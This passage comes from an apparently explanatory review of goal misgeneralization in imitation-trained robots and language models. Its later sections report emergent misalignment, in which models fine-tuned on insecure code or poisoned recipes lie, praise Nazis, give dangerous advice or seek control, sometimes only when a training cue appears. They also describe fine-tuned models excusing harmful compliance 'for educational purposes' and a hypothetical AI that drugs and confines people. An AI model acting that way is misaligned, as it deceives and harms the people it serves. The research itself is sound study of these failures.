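More demonstrations of the same kind barely affected these habits. Doubling their number raised overall success from 42% to 48%, but the robot still lifted an empty gripper 80% of the time. PerturBot, the study's training method, adds distracting objects to the wrist images without changing the correct movement, uses more detailed instructions, and includes pieces of random or failed runs labeled with what the robot actually did. With this method, success rose to 84%, diversions fell to 20%, and empty lifts fell to 24%.

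Removing the wrist camera reduced diversions even further, to 12%, but overall success fell to 26%. A useful test must therefore also check that the policy responds when it should. Liu and colleagues' GroundFscore does this on recorded observations:

score = 2S(1 − R) / (S + 1 − R)

R measures how much the policy's predicted movement changes after an irrelevant edit, such as an added distractor. S measures how much of the required change the policy makes after a relevant edit, such as a new target. A policy that ignores its input has R = 0 but also S = 0, so it scores zero. Across 36 trained policies, this score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with avoiding shortcut failures on the real robot, compared with 0.31 for ordinary task success. An open-loop test can be informative about closed-loop behavior if it separates the cue from the evidence.

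### Replay, tracking or a competent wrong task

The three explanations make the same prediction in an unchanged scene. A robot that replays a movement, one that tracks the soup can, and one that aims to put the soup in the basket will all put the soup in the basket. They come apart when somebody moves things while the instruction asks for something else:

| Change to the scene | Replays a movement | Tracks the familiar object | Carries out the familiar task |
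|---|---|---|---|
| The soup moves | Reaches for the old place | Picks up the soup | Puts the soup in the basket |
| The basket moves too | Reaches for the old place | Picks up the soup but may miss the basket | Puts the soup in the basket |

Replay fits Zhou and colleagues' robot best, since it reached for the usual place whether the bottle had moved or was gone. The lift after an empty grasp also looks like a short fragment of replay. A robot that replays a movement lacks the skill of directing it at an object, and closing a gripper on nothing is not much of a task. The robot also wouldn't return to its task after a push. LIBERO's actions are changes in the gripper's pose, so the same sequence from a different start ends in a different place. The low scores of π0 and OpenVLA-OFT from altered starting poses are consistent with this, although an unfamiliar pose could also disrupt a policy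 that had a target. Replay therefore doesn't give the robot a target that could count as a goal. An arm that reached the same empty spot from many starting poses would have a target, because it would have to adjust its movement to each start instead of replaying one.

Tracking fits the real-arm trials in which π0.5 fell back on the cup even though its position varied. The robot can still locate, reach for and grasp an object. Picking one up from varied positions is a substantial, if limited, task. Grant and colleagues' control trials show that π0.5 can adjust when the object moves, but in those trials the instruction matched the target. The diversions in PerturBot involve a related fault, in which the robot went to a conspicuous object rather than a familiar one. "Go to whatever is prominent in the wrist image" describes that behavior more simply than a goal does.

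Fang and colleagues' simulations are the best evidence for competence at the familiar task. A robot that completes the old task in 60.9% or 78.6% of runs has clearly kept the skills for it, and moving an object to its destination is a substantial task. But even 78.6% is well short of optimal, and because the layouts were unchanged, replay could explain much of the success. Gerigk and colleagues' crossed-viewpoint results are similarly limited, because their shortcut rate counts where the gripper first closes, not whether the robot completes the wrong task. None of these figures measures whether the robot would resume the old task if someone pushed the arm away or moved the basket during a run.

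Tracking and competence at the familiar task both indicate a target that could be called a goal. Shah and colleagues' definition also requires the policy to be capable of the requested task, and the evidence for this is stronger for π0.5 than for OpenVLA-OFT. π0.5's success at the requested task more than doubled when the familiar object was gone. On the real arm, it succeeded in 3 of 40 trials across four alternative tasks when its training included no demonstrations of them, and in 22 of 40 with two demonstrations of each. Adding so few demonstrations is close to the quick tuning the definition requires. OpenVLA-OFT completes the familiar task more often, but it seldom manages the requested one even without the familiar object, so much of its failure may be a lack of capability.

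## Language models trained on demonstrations

Engineers can clone the way people write just as they clone the way people drive, with words in place of steering angles. They start from a language model that has learned to predict text, then train it further on examples of good answers. This step is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) sets out the correspondence with a policy. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The probability of a whole answer y to a question x is the product of the probabilities of its n tokens:

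π(y | x) = π(y_1 | x) · π(y_2 | x, y_1) · … · π(y_n | x, y_1, …, y_{n−1})

Training raises the logarithm of this product for the demonstrated answers, which is equivalent to lowering the log loss of behavioral cloning (BC). *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn* (2025) therefore models SFT as a special case of BC.

During training, a language model predicts each token from the expert's earlier tokens, but in use it predicts from its own. If it departs from the expert's wording with a probability of 1% per token, it reproduces a 200-token answer exactly only 13% of the time. Most of these departures are harmless because many wordings serve the same purpose, but writing for the wrong purpose is a more serious error.

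### A model of many writers

A driving policy usually copies drivers who all want much the same thing. A language model learns from the text of countless people with conflicting beliefs and aims. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that a model can predict such text well only if it infers from the context what kind of person is writing. If z stands for the writer's beliefs and aims, the ideal prediction is a weighted average:

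p(next word | text) = Σ_z p(next word | text, z) · p(z | text)

The factor p(z | text) measures how well each kind of writer fits the text so far, and the other factor is the probability of what that kind of writer would write next. A model can get either factor wrong. If it gets p(z | text) wrong, every word it produces may be sensible for some writer but not for the writer of this text.

Andreas demonstrates this with an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe another, and the rest believe both, even where the sets contradict each other. Each article is an unsigned list of ten statements by one author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles. A simple classifier using the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the author's type in new articles 98% of the time. If each token is one statement and the two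 sets are equally large and don't overlap, this is close to the best possible accuracy. An author who believes both sets will pick all five statements from a single set one time in 16, so even an ideal classifier would be wrong in 1 case in 48.

The inferred author also affected what the network wrote. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for one type of author, 89% of the articles it produced fitted that type. He cites a similar result by Radford and colleagues, who trained a network on 82 million product reviews. One unit in that network tracked whether a review was favorable, and fixing the unit at an extreme value made the network write favorable or unfavorable reviews.

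Andreas's encyclopedia network can write like any of the encyclopedia's authors once the context or an experimenter has determined which one, but it has no consistent beliefs from one article to the next. An aim in this sense belongs to the writer that the model is currently imitating, and a different context can change it. Andreas doesn't conclude that a language model is itself an agent with aims.

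A model may also represent a person's aim correctly but fail to use it, so a reply that misses the aim doesn't prove that the model inferred it wrongly. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, tested six models on messages, such as one sharing a finished project, whose senders wanted either recognition or an evaluation. A simple classifier could detect the sender's wish in the internal activity of all six models, but three did not act on it by default.

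### "What's 6?"

In one experiment, Shah and colleagues had Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3. The prompt described a computer that asks the user for the value of any unknown and then gives the answer. It then gave ten sample dialogues, each with exactly two unknowns. They tested Gopher on expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each count.

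Gopher coped with one unknown and with three. But when it had to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?", and only after the user replied "6" did it answer 8. The ten dialogues fit at least three rules, which differ in the number of questions they lead to:

| Rule | No unknowns | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about each unknown | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Always ask two questions | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
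| Ask about each unknown, but at least one question | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Gopher's typical behavior matches the last row. It had therefore learned more than the outward form of the dialogues, because copying that form would have led it to ask two questions every time. It also did not follow part of its instructions, since the prompt mentioned "zero or more unknown variables" and told the computer to answer once it knew all the values.

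Gopher's original training was BC on a huge collection of text, which taught the model to continue whatever pattern a document begins. The ten dialogues in this experiment served as the beginning of a document, without changing any weights, so they did not train a policy the way driving records do. In Andreas's terms, they changed p(z | text), the model's estimate of what kind of speaker the computer is. A speaker who always checks something with the user first fits all ten dialogues.

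Shah and colleagues describe the result as a misgeneralized goal, "to query the user at least once before giving an answer". One reader objected that crediting a language model with goals is awkward when next-word prediction can simply match the wrong pattern. The label fits Shah and colleagues' definition, which doesn't require an inner goal. But "it aims to ask at least once" and "its first turn is always a question" predict the same dialogues, so describing the behavior as a goal adds no predictive value here. The two descriptions would predict different behavior if the user refused to answer the question. A model that aimed to get a value from the user would ask again or rephrase the question, whereas one that followed the pattern of turns would probably accept any reply and go on to the answer.

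### The same model, trained by demonstration and by reward

*What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the usual argument against imitation, which is that a model can learn whatever a person can demonstrate, but not what a person can only judge. The model copies the expert's path without learning why it was good. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training Llama-3.2-Vision-11B with supervised fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning.

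One task was a card game in which the model had to combine four cards into a formula that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, under a rule given in the prompt. The other task was to follow directions through city streets. The model learned to give its turns as compass directions such as "north", and in the test it had to use "left", "right" and similar terms instead. Each task had a text version and one with images.

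The researchers first trained the model with SFT, then continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using equal amounts of computation. The table shows the share of card games solved and the share of correct navigation steps under the changed rules.

| Task | Starting point | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
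| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Further training on demonstrations made the model worse at every task whose rules had changed, while training with rewards made it better. The same happened when the rules stayed fixed and the images changed. The model's success rate at navigating other cities was initially 16.7%. Training on New York streets raised it to 77.8% when the model learned from rewards and lowered it to 11.1% when it learned from demonstrations.

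The contrast is less clear-cut than the study's title suggests. Without any SFT, reinforcement learning failed completely, because the original model's rambling answers produced no usable reward signal. The model trained by reinforcement learning could also revise its answers after feedback from a checking program. Its score under the changed card rules improved by 5.99 percentage points with up to ten checks, but by only 0.48 with one. Practice at correcting mistakes may therefore account for much of the gain in the card game.

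Rewards also did not teach the model to read the rules, because the rules stayed fixed during reinforcement learning too, and a policy that ignored them would have earned just as much. A more plausible explanation is that the model could already follow a stated rule, and that reinforcement learning, which strengthens some of the model's own answers, preserved this ability while SFT weakened it. Consistent with this, Chu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could not restore performance under the new rules when it started from a model that had already had too much SFT. That model kept falling back on the old rules.

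### Playing well by the old rules

A low score under a new rule could mean that the model has lost its skill or that it is still skillfully following the old rule. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) used a control to distinguish these possibilities. They trained models on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The Sokoban demonstrations used the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", and the test prompts replaced them with numbers, letters or symbols. In the control, which the researchers call a fake environment, the prompt also listed new commands, but the program still accepted only the old ones.

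| Model and task | Old prompt | New prompt, new rule scored | New prompt, old rule scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Sokoban | 0.98 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Llama, Sokoban | 0.92 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Llama, cards | 0.71 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Qwen, cards | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.01 |

In three of the four cases, the model ignored the announcement and played almost as well as before. Qwen was the exception when playing cards. It sometimes applied the new values and almost never succeeded by the old ones, so its remaining failures were not competent play under the old rule.

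Lin and colleagues attribute the pattern to the fixed prompt. The positions of the boxes varied in training but the names of the commands never did, so the models learned to use the positions and ignore the names. Early in training, the models still followed the new instructions quite often, but this ability then declined rapidly. The robots that ignored their instructions did so for a similar reason, since the scene alone had been enough to identify the task.

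To fix this, Lin and colleagues replaced the four commands with random words in every training example and stated in the prompt what each word meant, so the model could not predict the correct command without using the prompt. Qwen's success rate with unfamiliar commands rose from 0 to between 0.84 and 0.92, and its success rate by the old rule fell to 0. But varied prompts did not help with harder puzzles. On a larger grid with two boxes, the success rate fell from 0.19 to 0.09.

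Demonstrations that included written reasoning did help there. With both changes, Qwen solved 40% of the hardest puzzles and at least 97% of those with new commands, compared with 10% and at most 76% after reinforcement learning. These comparisons make SFT look somewhat better than it is. The Llama model trained with reinforcement learning was a weak baseline, since it solved only 43% of the ordinary Sokoban puzzles. The researchers also picked the best version of each model by its average score on the tests themselves.

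### Better demonstrations and where they come from

Other replies to Chu and colleagues reach similar conclusions about reasoning in general. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that some studies had stopped training too early. They fine-tuned a model on 20,480 mathematics problems with long written solutions. Its performance in several other areas first fell, then rose above the starting level by the end of eight passes through the data. Its score on a test of graduate-level science rose from 44.1% to 63.3%.

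Part of what the model learned from the solutions seems to have been a way of working. Training on solutions to a simple number game, including the checking and backtracking, raised the same model's score on a mathematics competition from 14.7% to 41.7%. Training on mathematics solutions without the working raised it only to 17.0%. Weaker models given the same data tended to copy the length of the solutions without the benefit. The fine-tuned models also complied with harmful requests more often, and in their written reasoning they justified this with phrases such as "for educational purposes".

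Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point to unequal amounts of data in comparisons of SFT with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning typically tries eight answers to each problem, while SFT often gets a single correct one. After training on mathematics with one answer per problem, SFT did worse than reinforcement learning on other kinds of reasoning. It did as well when given as many answers as reinforcement learning had used, about 138,000. Some 98,000 of these were wrong, but they may have contained useful steps. SFT did better than reinforcement learning when trained on a mixture of answers from two models.

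*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) likewise proposes filtering the demonstrations to narrow the gap, but for models that take images as well as text. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that poor generalization may come from unfavorable training conditions rather than from SFT itself.

These replies refute the claim that imitation can only teach a model to memorize, but they don't show that rewards are unnecessary. In both cases, SFT passed on good solutions that reinforcement learning had found. Lin and colleagues took their written reasoning from a model already trained on each task with reinforcement learning. In Hou and colleagues' best mixture, 90% of the answers came from the model trained with reinforcement learning.

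Lin and colleagues' control supports the view that the model learned a surface rule rather than a wrong goal. The Sokoban policy that writes "up" when it should write "1" still pushes the box toward the target. It would succeed again if a program translated its commands, so the error is in how it writes its moves. The card player comes closer to having a wrong goal, because it solves a different arithmetic problem from the one in the prompt, but the rule "count every jack as 10" still describes its error completely.

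### From insecure code to harmful advice

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code. In the training examples, the user asked for help with a programming task, and the assistant supplied code with security flaws that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. In conversations unrelated to code, the resulting model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). This effect is known as emergent misalignment.

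*Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. If training on flawed code were enough to cause harmful answers, the educational version should have caused them too. In Andreas's terms, an assistant who adds flaws secretly, rather than providing them for a class, is probably a malicious writer. Fine-tuning may have made the model more likely to write like one in general.

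Dubiński and colleagues, who include some of the original researchers, have since weakened this evidence. They trained GPT-4.1 on the educational examples and found that it did give misaligned answers when the test questions contained cues from the training prompts. They found the same after training on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. The table compares answers to general questions with and without a system prompt telling the model to fill in a code template.

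| Model | Insecure code in the mixture | Misaligned answers, usual format | Misaligned answers, code template |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |

A cue from the training data can thus bring out behavior that a standard test misses, even after 10,000 further examples of helpful conversation. This dependence on a cue resembles a shortcut, but the cue also triggers behavior that was not in the training examples. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of requests from someone bored on a fishing trip, and to none from someone bored on a road trip. Learning only to put poison in fish recipes would not explain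 the misaligned answers about the fishing trip, so the model had learned something broader that was still tied to a narrow range of situations.

### Damage, jailbreaks and different kinds of harm

The model might also have given bad answers because fine-tuning had made it less capable. The recipe experiment counts against this, because the model's accuracy on a standard test of truthfulness did not fall. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested this on a larger scale, with eight models and thirteen harmful training sets. For twelve of these sets, they trained a second copy of each model on the same prompts with good answers. They compared the two copies on 3,202 test items, leaving out items on the subject of the training data, and checked separately for incoherent answers and lost abilities.

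The copies trained on good answers showed almost no increase in misalignment. The misalignment therefore came from the harmful content of the demonstrations, not from fine-tuning in general or from the test prompts alone. However, Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once per dataset, so chance differences between training runs could affect individual results.

Models with the same overall rate of misalignment also differed in what they did wrong. Domingues and colleagues cite earlier work by Wang and colleagues in which training on insecure code led to control-seeking and privacy violations, while training on incorrect advice led to harmful recommendations. If the models had all acquired the same evil aim, their faults should have been more alike.

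### A persona or a matter of distance

Several research groups explain emergent misalignment by a persona, a malicious character that the model could already imitate and that fine-tuning strengthens. According to *Follow the Gradient*, Soligo and colleagues argue that becoming broadly harmful is a more stable solution than becoming harmful in one narrow task, and fits the training examples with a lower loss. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) provides some evidence of a common mechanism. It ranks attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between words, by their connection with misaligned answers. Three of the top five were in the same places in every fine-tuned model.

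Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the persona in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* and offer a simpler predictor. Before any fine-tuning, they fed the training prompts and 822 test prompts to the original model and recorded its internal activity h. They then measured how far each test prompt lay from the average training prompt:

distance = 1 − cos(h_test, average h_train)

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that after fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the original models. These figures probably overstate how well distance predicts the harmfulness of a single answer, because the researchers averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer's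 result. The paper also found that activity before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores afterward.

Training on bad medical advice caused less misalignment when Li and colleagues rewrote the same advice as code. Across all their models and datasets, the code format produced 52.5% less misalignment on average than the conversational format. Most test questions are conversational, so this result fits the idea that the effect weakens as test questions become less similar to the training data.

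To test the persona directly, Li and colleagues told ordinary models to act evil. On average, the harmfulness of their answers had a correlation of only −0.08 with distance from the fine-tuning data, compared with −0.75 for fine-tuned models on the same prompts. But the correlation varied widely between models. For Olmo, it was −0.66 with the evil instruction and −0.65 after fine-tuning, so this test did not distinguish the two.

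The researchers also looked for a common direction in the networks' activity. In Olmo, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar, with a cosine of 0.77, but those for bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, with a cosine of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model even raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%. These results are consistent with the finding about attention heads, since the same parts of a network can carry different signals.

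Distance from the training data predicts where harmful answers will appear, but it doesn't explain why they are harmful. A model that had only learned to add security flaws would have learned nothing it could apply to a question about boredom, however close that question was to the training data. Something like an inferred aim still best explains the content of the answers, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that it applies more strongly the more the situation resembles the training examples. This rules out an evil character that is always present, but it is compatible with what Dubiński and colleagues call conditional personas. Domingues and colleagues consider the cause unresolved, because each explanation is based on a different combination of models and data.

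### Putting the three questions to a writer

The models in all three experiments keep many skills. Gopher can still ask about unknowns and usually adds correctly. Lin and colleagues' models still solve puzzles, and the model trained on poisoned recipes is as truthful as before on ordinary questions. But Shah and colleagues' definition requires that a model be able to do the intended task after a little tuning. One extra sample dialogue without unknowns would plausibly be enough for Gopher. It is doubtful that a little tuning would be enough for a model with too much SFT, given that Chu and colleagues could not restore such a model's ability to follow new rules with reinforcement learning.

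Sokoban under the old commands is the clearest example of a substantial task that a model still does nearly optimally. Asking one needless question before doing a sum is a much less substantial task. There is no comparable example for the models with emergent misalignment. Even with the code template, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers less than half the time, which is less often than one would expect from a system that aims to do harm.

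None of these experiments interrupted a model's behavior partway through and checked whether the model resumed it. For emergent misalignment, an experimenter could insert a few honest, helpful replies into the conversation as if the model had written them. A model with a fixed harmful aim should return to harmful answers at the next opportunity. If the model is instead continuing the text as the most likely writer would, the inserted replies are evidence of a different writer, so harmful answers should become rarer.

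## Where the cases agree and differ: wrong cue, wrong belief or wrong goal

None of the six kinds of failed imitation clearly matches the CoinRun agent on all three questions. The table compares them with the two reference cases.

| Case | Keeps the needed skills? | Still does a substantial task nearly optimally? | Returns to that task when displaced? | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler classifier (reference) | Partly | No | Does not apply | Wrong cue |
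| CoinRun agent (reference) | Yes | Yes, reaching the right-hand end | Probably | Wrong goal |
| Car that copies its brake light | Partly | No | No | Wrong cue |
| Policies that repeat their last action | Stuck cars mostly do, falling robots don't | No | Not tested | Wrong cue |
| Imitators without the expert's information | Mostly | The car on ice does, the slot-machine player doesn't | The slot-machine player doesn't | Wrong belief |
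| Cars that steer for route markers | Mostly | Doubtful | Yes | Wrong cue, possibly a wrong goal |
| Robot arms that do the familiar task | Depends on the model | Partly | Not tested | Replayed movement in some runs, possibly a wrong goal in others |
| Language models trained on demonstrations | Mostly | Only the Sokoban player does | Not tested | Wrong cue, or an inferred aim in the harmful models |

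### Rules that fit the same recordings

In every case, more than one rule fits the recordings well. Two policies that give the expert's actions the same probabilities on every recorded observation have the same loss, however differently they behave on other observations. For example, the names of the Sokoban commands never changed in training, so a policy that read them and one that ignored them did equally well.

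The right and wrong rules don't always fit the recordings equally well. With the brake light, watching the road gives a lower loss, but only because of 400 frames in 10,000. With the slot machine, the wrong rule gives the lower loss, because the expert's past pulls indicate which arm is best, and a policy that treats past pulls as evidence predicts the recordings better. More recordings of the same kind can therefore help with the brake light, but not with the command names or the slot machine.

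This pattern supports Gao and colleagues' advice to look for the causes of imitation failures in data coverage, history length, training choices and changed conditions rather than in supervised learning itself. They add that policies trained on human demonstrations have solved some tasks that the reinforcement learning methods in the same comparison could not.

The cases differ in what we need to know to predict the policy's errors. If the policy uses a wrong cue, we only need the rule that maps its input to its action. If it has a wrong belief, we can use that belief to predict several related errors, like those of the car on ice. If it has a wrong goal, we can use that goal to predict where the policy will end up, whatever obstacles it meets.

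### Three standards of success for an imitator

One argument against calling any of these failures a wrong goal is that an imitator has no reward to be wrong about. Langosco and colleagues do introduce goal misgeneralization as the pursuit of something other than the training reward. But researchers can still apply the formal definition to a clone by supplying a reward after training. They then have to decide what counts as success, and the verdict depends on their choice:

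| What the cloned car does | Matches the expert's actions? | Does the expert's task? | Does what the designers intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds, because the driver always sped | Yes | Yes | No |
| Safely passes a truck on the left, where the driver would have gone right | No | Yes | Yes |
| Takes an icy bend too fast, because it lacks the driver's weather forecast | No, but it may come as close as its inputs allow | No | No |
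| Turns across the oncoming lane toward a route marker | No | No | No |

The training loss measures only how closely actions match the expert's. By that standard, the harmless detour around the truck is an error and the speeding car is not. There is also little reason to talk about goals, since every failure is a wrong prediction.

If the standard is the expert's task, someone has to work out what that task was. Langosco and colleagues cite Amin and Singh's distinction between two reasons why behavior may not reveal a reward function. The first is harmless because the different reward functions produce the same choices everywhere, as when we double every weight in Alice's flight formula. The second is that the observed choices may be optimal for two rewards that differ in situations nobody has recorded. This is how the booking program came to choose expensive night flights.

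The designers' intention is the most useful standard for safety, because by that standard even a perfect copy of a bad driver is a failure. But the speeding car does not show goal misgeneralization. It also sped in its training conditions, so the mistake was the designers' choice of which driver to copy.

An imitator can also acquire a goal, including a wrong one, without receiving a reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that humans are agents with goals, so a language model that imitates them is imitating agents. Without a reward, nothing in training corrects a policy that predicts the expert well but misses the designers' intention.

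### Cloning the CoinRun agent

Another argument holds that the training method settles the matter, because reinforcement learning produces goals and supervised learning produces shortcuts. To test this, suppose engineers clone the CoinRun agent so well that the copy gives every action the same probability as the original does, on every possible observation. In any level, the copy and the original are then equally likely to produce any given trajectory τ:

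P(τ | copy, level) = P(τ | original, level)

Langosco and colleagues' formal definition must therefore classify the original and the copy the same way. If the original has the wrong goal, so does the copy, even though the copy was trained by supervised learning. The copy has no critic, but the original uses its critic only in training, not to choose moves.

Shah and colleagues' definition depends on whether a little tuning would get the model to do the intended task. Two networks that behave identically can respond differently to further training, so the definition can classify them differently. If the copy were much harder to redirect to the coin than the original, only the original would count as goal misgeneralization.

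Researchers do clone agents of this kind. CoinRun is one of sixteen games with computer-generated levels in the Procgen suite. *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes copying trained Procgen agents by minimizing the KL divergence between the copy's action probabilities and the original's. The copy learns how likely the original was to take each action, which an ordinary demonstration doesn't show. Real copies are still imperfect, and are probably least accurate on unfamiliar observations, such as a coin in the middle of a level.

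Suppose the expert seeks the coin wherever it is, but the engineers record the expert only in levels with the coin at the far right. An expert that ran right and ignored coins would produce practically the same recordings. If the recordings were identical, a learner with the same random seed would end up with the same policy whichever expert it had watched. If that policy then ran past a coin in a new place, it would match the expert that ignores coins but not the one that seeks them. Whether the policy matches its expert therefore depends on which expert was recorded, and neither the recordings nor the policy contain that information. If the designers wanted the policy to get the coin, it fails by their standard in both cases.

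*Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020) reports a similar experiment. The researchers trained a CoinRun expert by reinforcement learning and cloned it from 1,000 states in each of 64 levels. On states from 2,000 levels, a training method called the AND-mask, which changes the network only in ways that are consistent across levels, predicted the expert better than ordinary training did. But the coin is at the far right of every level, according to *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced the game. Running right is therefore as consistent across levels as going to the coin, so requiring consistency doesn't favor either rule. The test couldn't have shown which rule the clone had learned, and it was also open-loop.

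Zisselman and colleagues' clones played two Procgen games, maze and heist. The cheese in the maze game changed position from level to level, so the policies could not learn to go to one fixed place. Langosco and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to train an agent with the cheese always in the upper right corner, and the agent went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. It still relied on location when the cheese's position varied during training within a region around the corner, unless the region was quite large.

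A clone trained with the goal in a fixed place might fail differently from an agent trained by trial and error. The trial-and-error agent visits many positions that a good player would avoid, and it learns to get out of them. A clone sees mostly the expert's positions, so it might play badly in an unfamiliar level instead of going skillfully to the wrong place. The training method is therefore evidence about which failure to expect, but it doesn't determine which one has occurred.

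### The dispute over "misgeneralization"

Some researchers object to the term "misgeneralization." In *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, Nate Soares, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, imagines two systems that tell people jokes and buy them flowers during training. One has learned a distorted concept of happiness, and when it becomes powerful enough, it locks people in cells and pumps them full of opiates. The other never aimed at happiness. It has several other goals, such as getting energy and memory, which together happened to produce pleasant behavior until it was deployed.

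Soares thinks "misgeneralization" is misleading for both systems, but especially for the one that never aimed at happiness, because a system can't misapply a concept it doesn't have. He compares that system to primates that evolved under selection for reproductive success and then invented condoms. They weren't misapplying a concept of reproductive success, because they had never been trying to maximize it.

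Steven Byrnes replied that "generalization" can mean just that a system learns in some situations and then acts in others, and that "mis" expresses the programmer's view of the result. Another reader thought "misgeneralization" still suggests that there is a natural, correct way to generalize, and preferred "malgeneralization", but conceded that it might sound like a claim of malice. A third commenter defended "goal misgeneralization" because "goal" here means a behavioral goal, which is any goal that accurately models what the system does. This commenter saw an analogous error in a classifier that detects snow instead of huskies, and called it concept misgeneralization.

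A coauthor of the CoinRun study applied the term "goal misgeneralization" to only one of Soares's systems, the one with the accidental balance of goals. A system that is rewarded for making people happy, and does so with drugs, still does well by its training objective, so the fault lies in the objective. The coauthor also called the study's definition flawed, partly because a system's inner goal might concern things outside the training environment, which the reward function doesn't cover.

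A natural standard of correct generalization for an imitator is what the expert would do in the new situation. Engineers can sometimes ask the expert, as in DAgger. This answers the worry about the "mis" in "goal misgeneralization", at least when the standard is matching the expert. Soares's objection still applies to "goal". A car that turns toward route markers probably never had the goal of following the road safely, so it had no such goal to misapply.

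### When better skills make the result worse

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, give a practical reason to keep the distinction. They describe a policy that plans with a learned transition model, which predicts what each action leads to, and a learned reward model, which scores the predicted outcomes. A better transition model should make incompetent failures rarer. But if the reward model is systematically wrong, better predictions help the policy reach the wrong outcome more reliably.

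Suppose a delivery robot should go to depot B, but its reward model favors depot A. With a poor map, it reaches A on half its trips, ends up at B by accident on a tenth, and gets lost on the rest. With a perfect map, it always reaches A, so better navigation reduces its correct deliveries from 10% to zero. Langosco and colleagues consider wrong goals potentially more dangerous than incompetence for a similar reason, since a capable agent can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad situations, whereas an incompetent one only causes accidents.

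Engineers can't usually find a separate reward model inside a cloned network. Ngo and colleagues therefore use a broader definition: a policy has an internal goal if it consistently chooses behavior by predicting whether that behavior will lead to certain favored outcomes. A car that merely turns toward the next marker would not have a goal in this sense. They consider it an open question how far networks without an explicit planning component choose behavior this way.

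The argument also isn't unique to goals, because a skin-cancer classifier that became better at spotting rulers would make more mistakes too. The cases differ in which improvements do harm. Becoming better at recognizing lesions would help the classifier, but becoming better at running and jumping, which the CoinRun agent would also need to collect coins, would take it past the coin in more levels. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They compare goal misgeneralization to shortcut learning, but emphasize shortcut reward functions instead of shortcut policies.

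The label therefore affects what an engineer should try first. If a policy relies on the wrong cue, hiding or scrambling the cue may be enough. If it holds a false belief about its surroundings, it needs to learn from the results of its own actions. If it has the wrong goal, it needs training situations in which the intended goal and the learned one require different behavior. Improving its general skills before that training could make matters worse.

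The robot arm tests hint at this danger. Given new instructions in old scenes, π0.5 was only slightly better than its predecessor π0 at the requested task, but it completed the old, unwanted task much more often. The two models differ in more than skill, however, so the result may have another cause.

### Searching for levels that separate two goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues study how to find such training situations automatically. They call a level "distinguishing" if a policy that pursues a proxy goal perfectly can still score far below the best possible on the true goal. In one of their games, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the corner of a maze. A level with the cheese elsewhere is usually distinguishing, because a mouse that just heads for the corner may miss the cheese.

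Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that ordinary reinforcement learning, which maximizes the average score over a fixed set of levels, can settle on a policy that always goes to the corner whenever distinguishing levels are rare enough. Suppose each level is worth at most 1 point and 1% of the training levels are distinguishing. The policy loses at most 0.01 points on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best average score may settle on it. If most of the levels it is used on after training are distinguishing, the policy does badly.

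Their alternative uses regret, the difference between the best possible expected score in a level and the policy's own. If V(π; θ) is the expected score of policy π in level θ, the regret is

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

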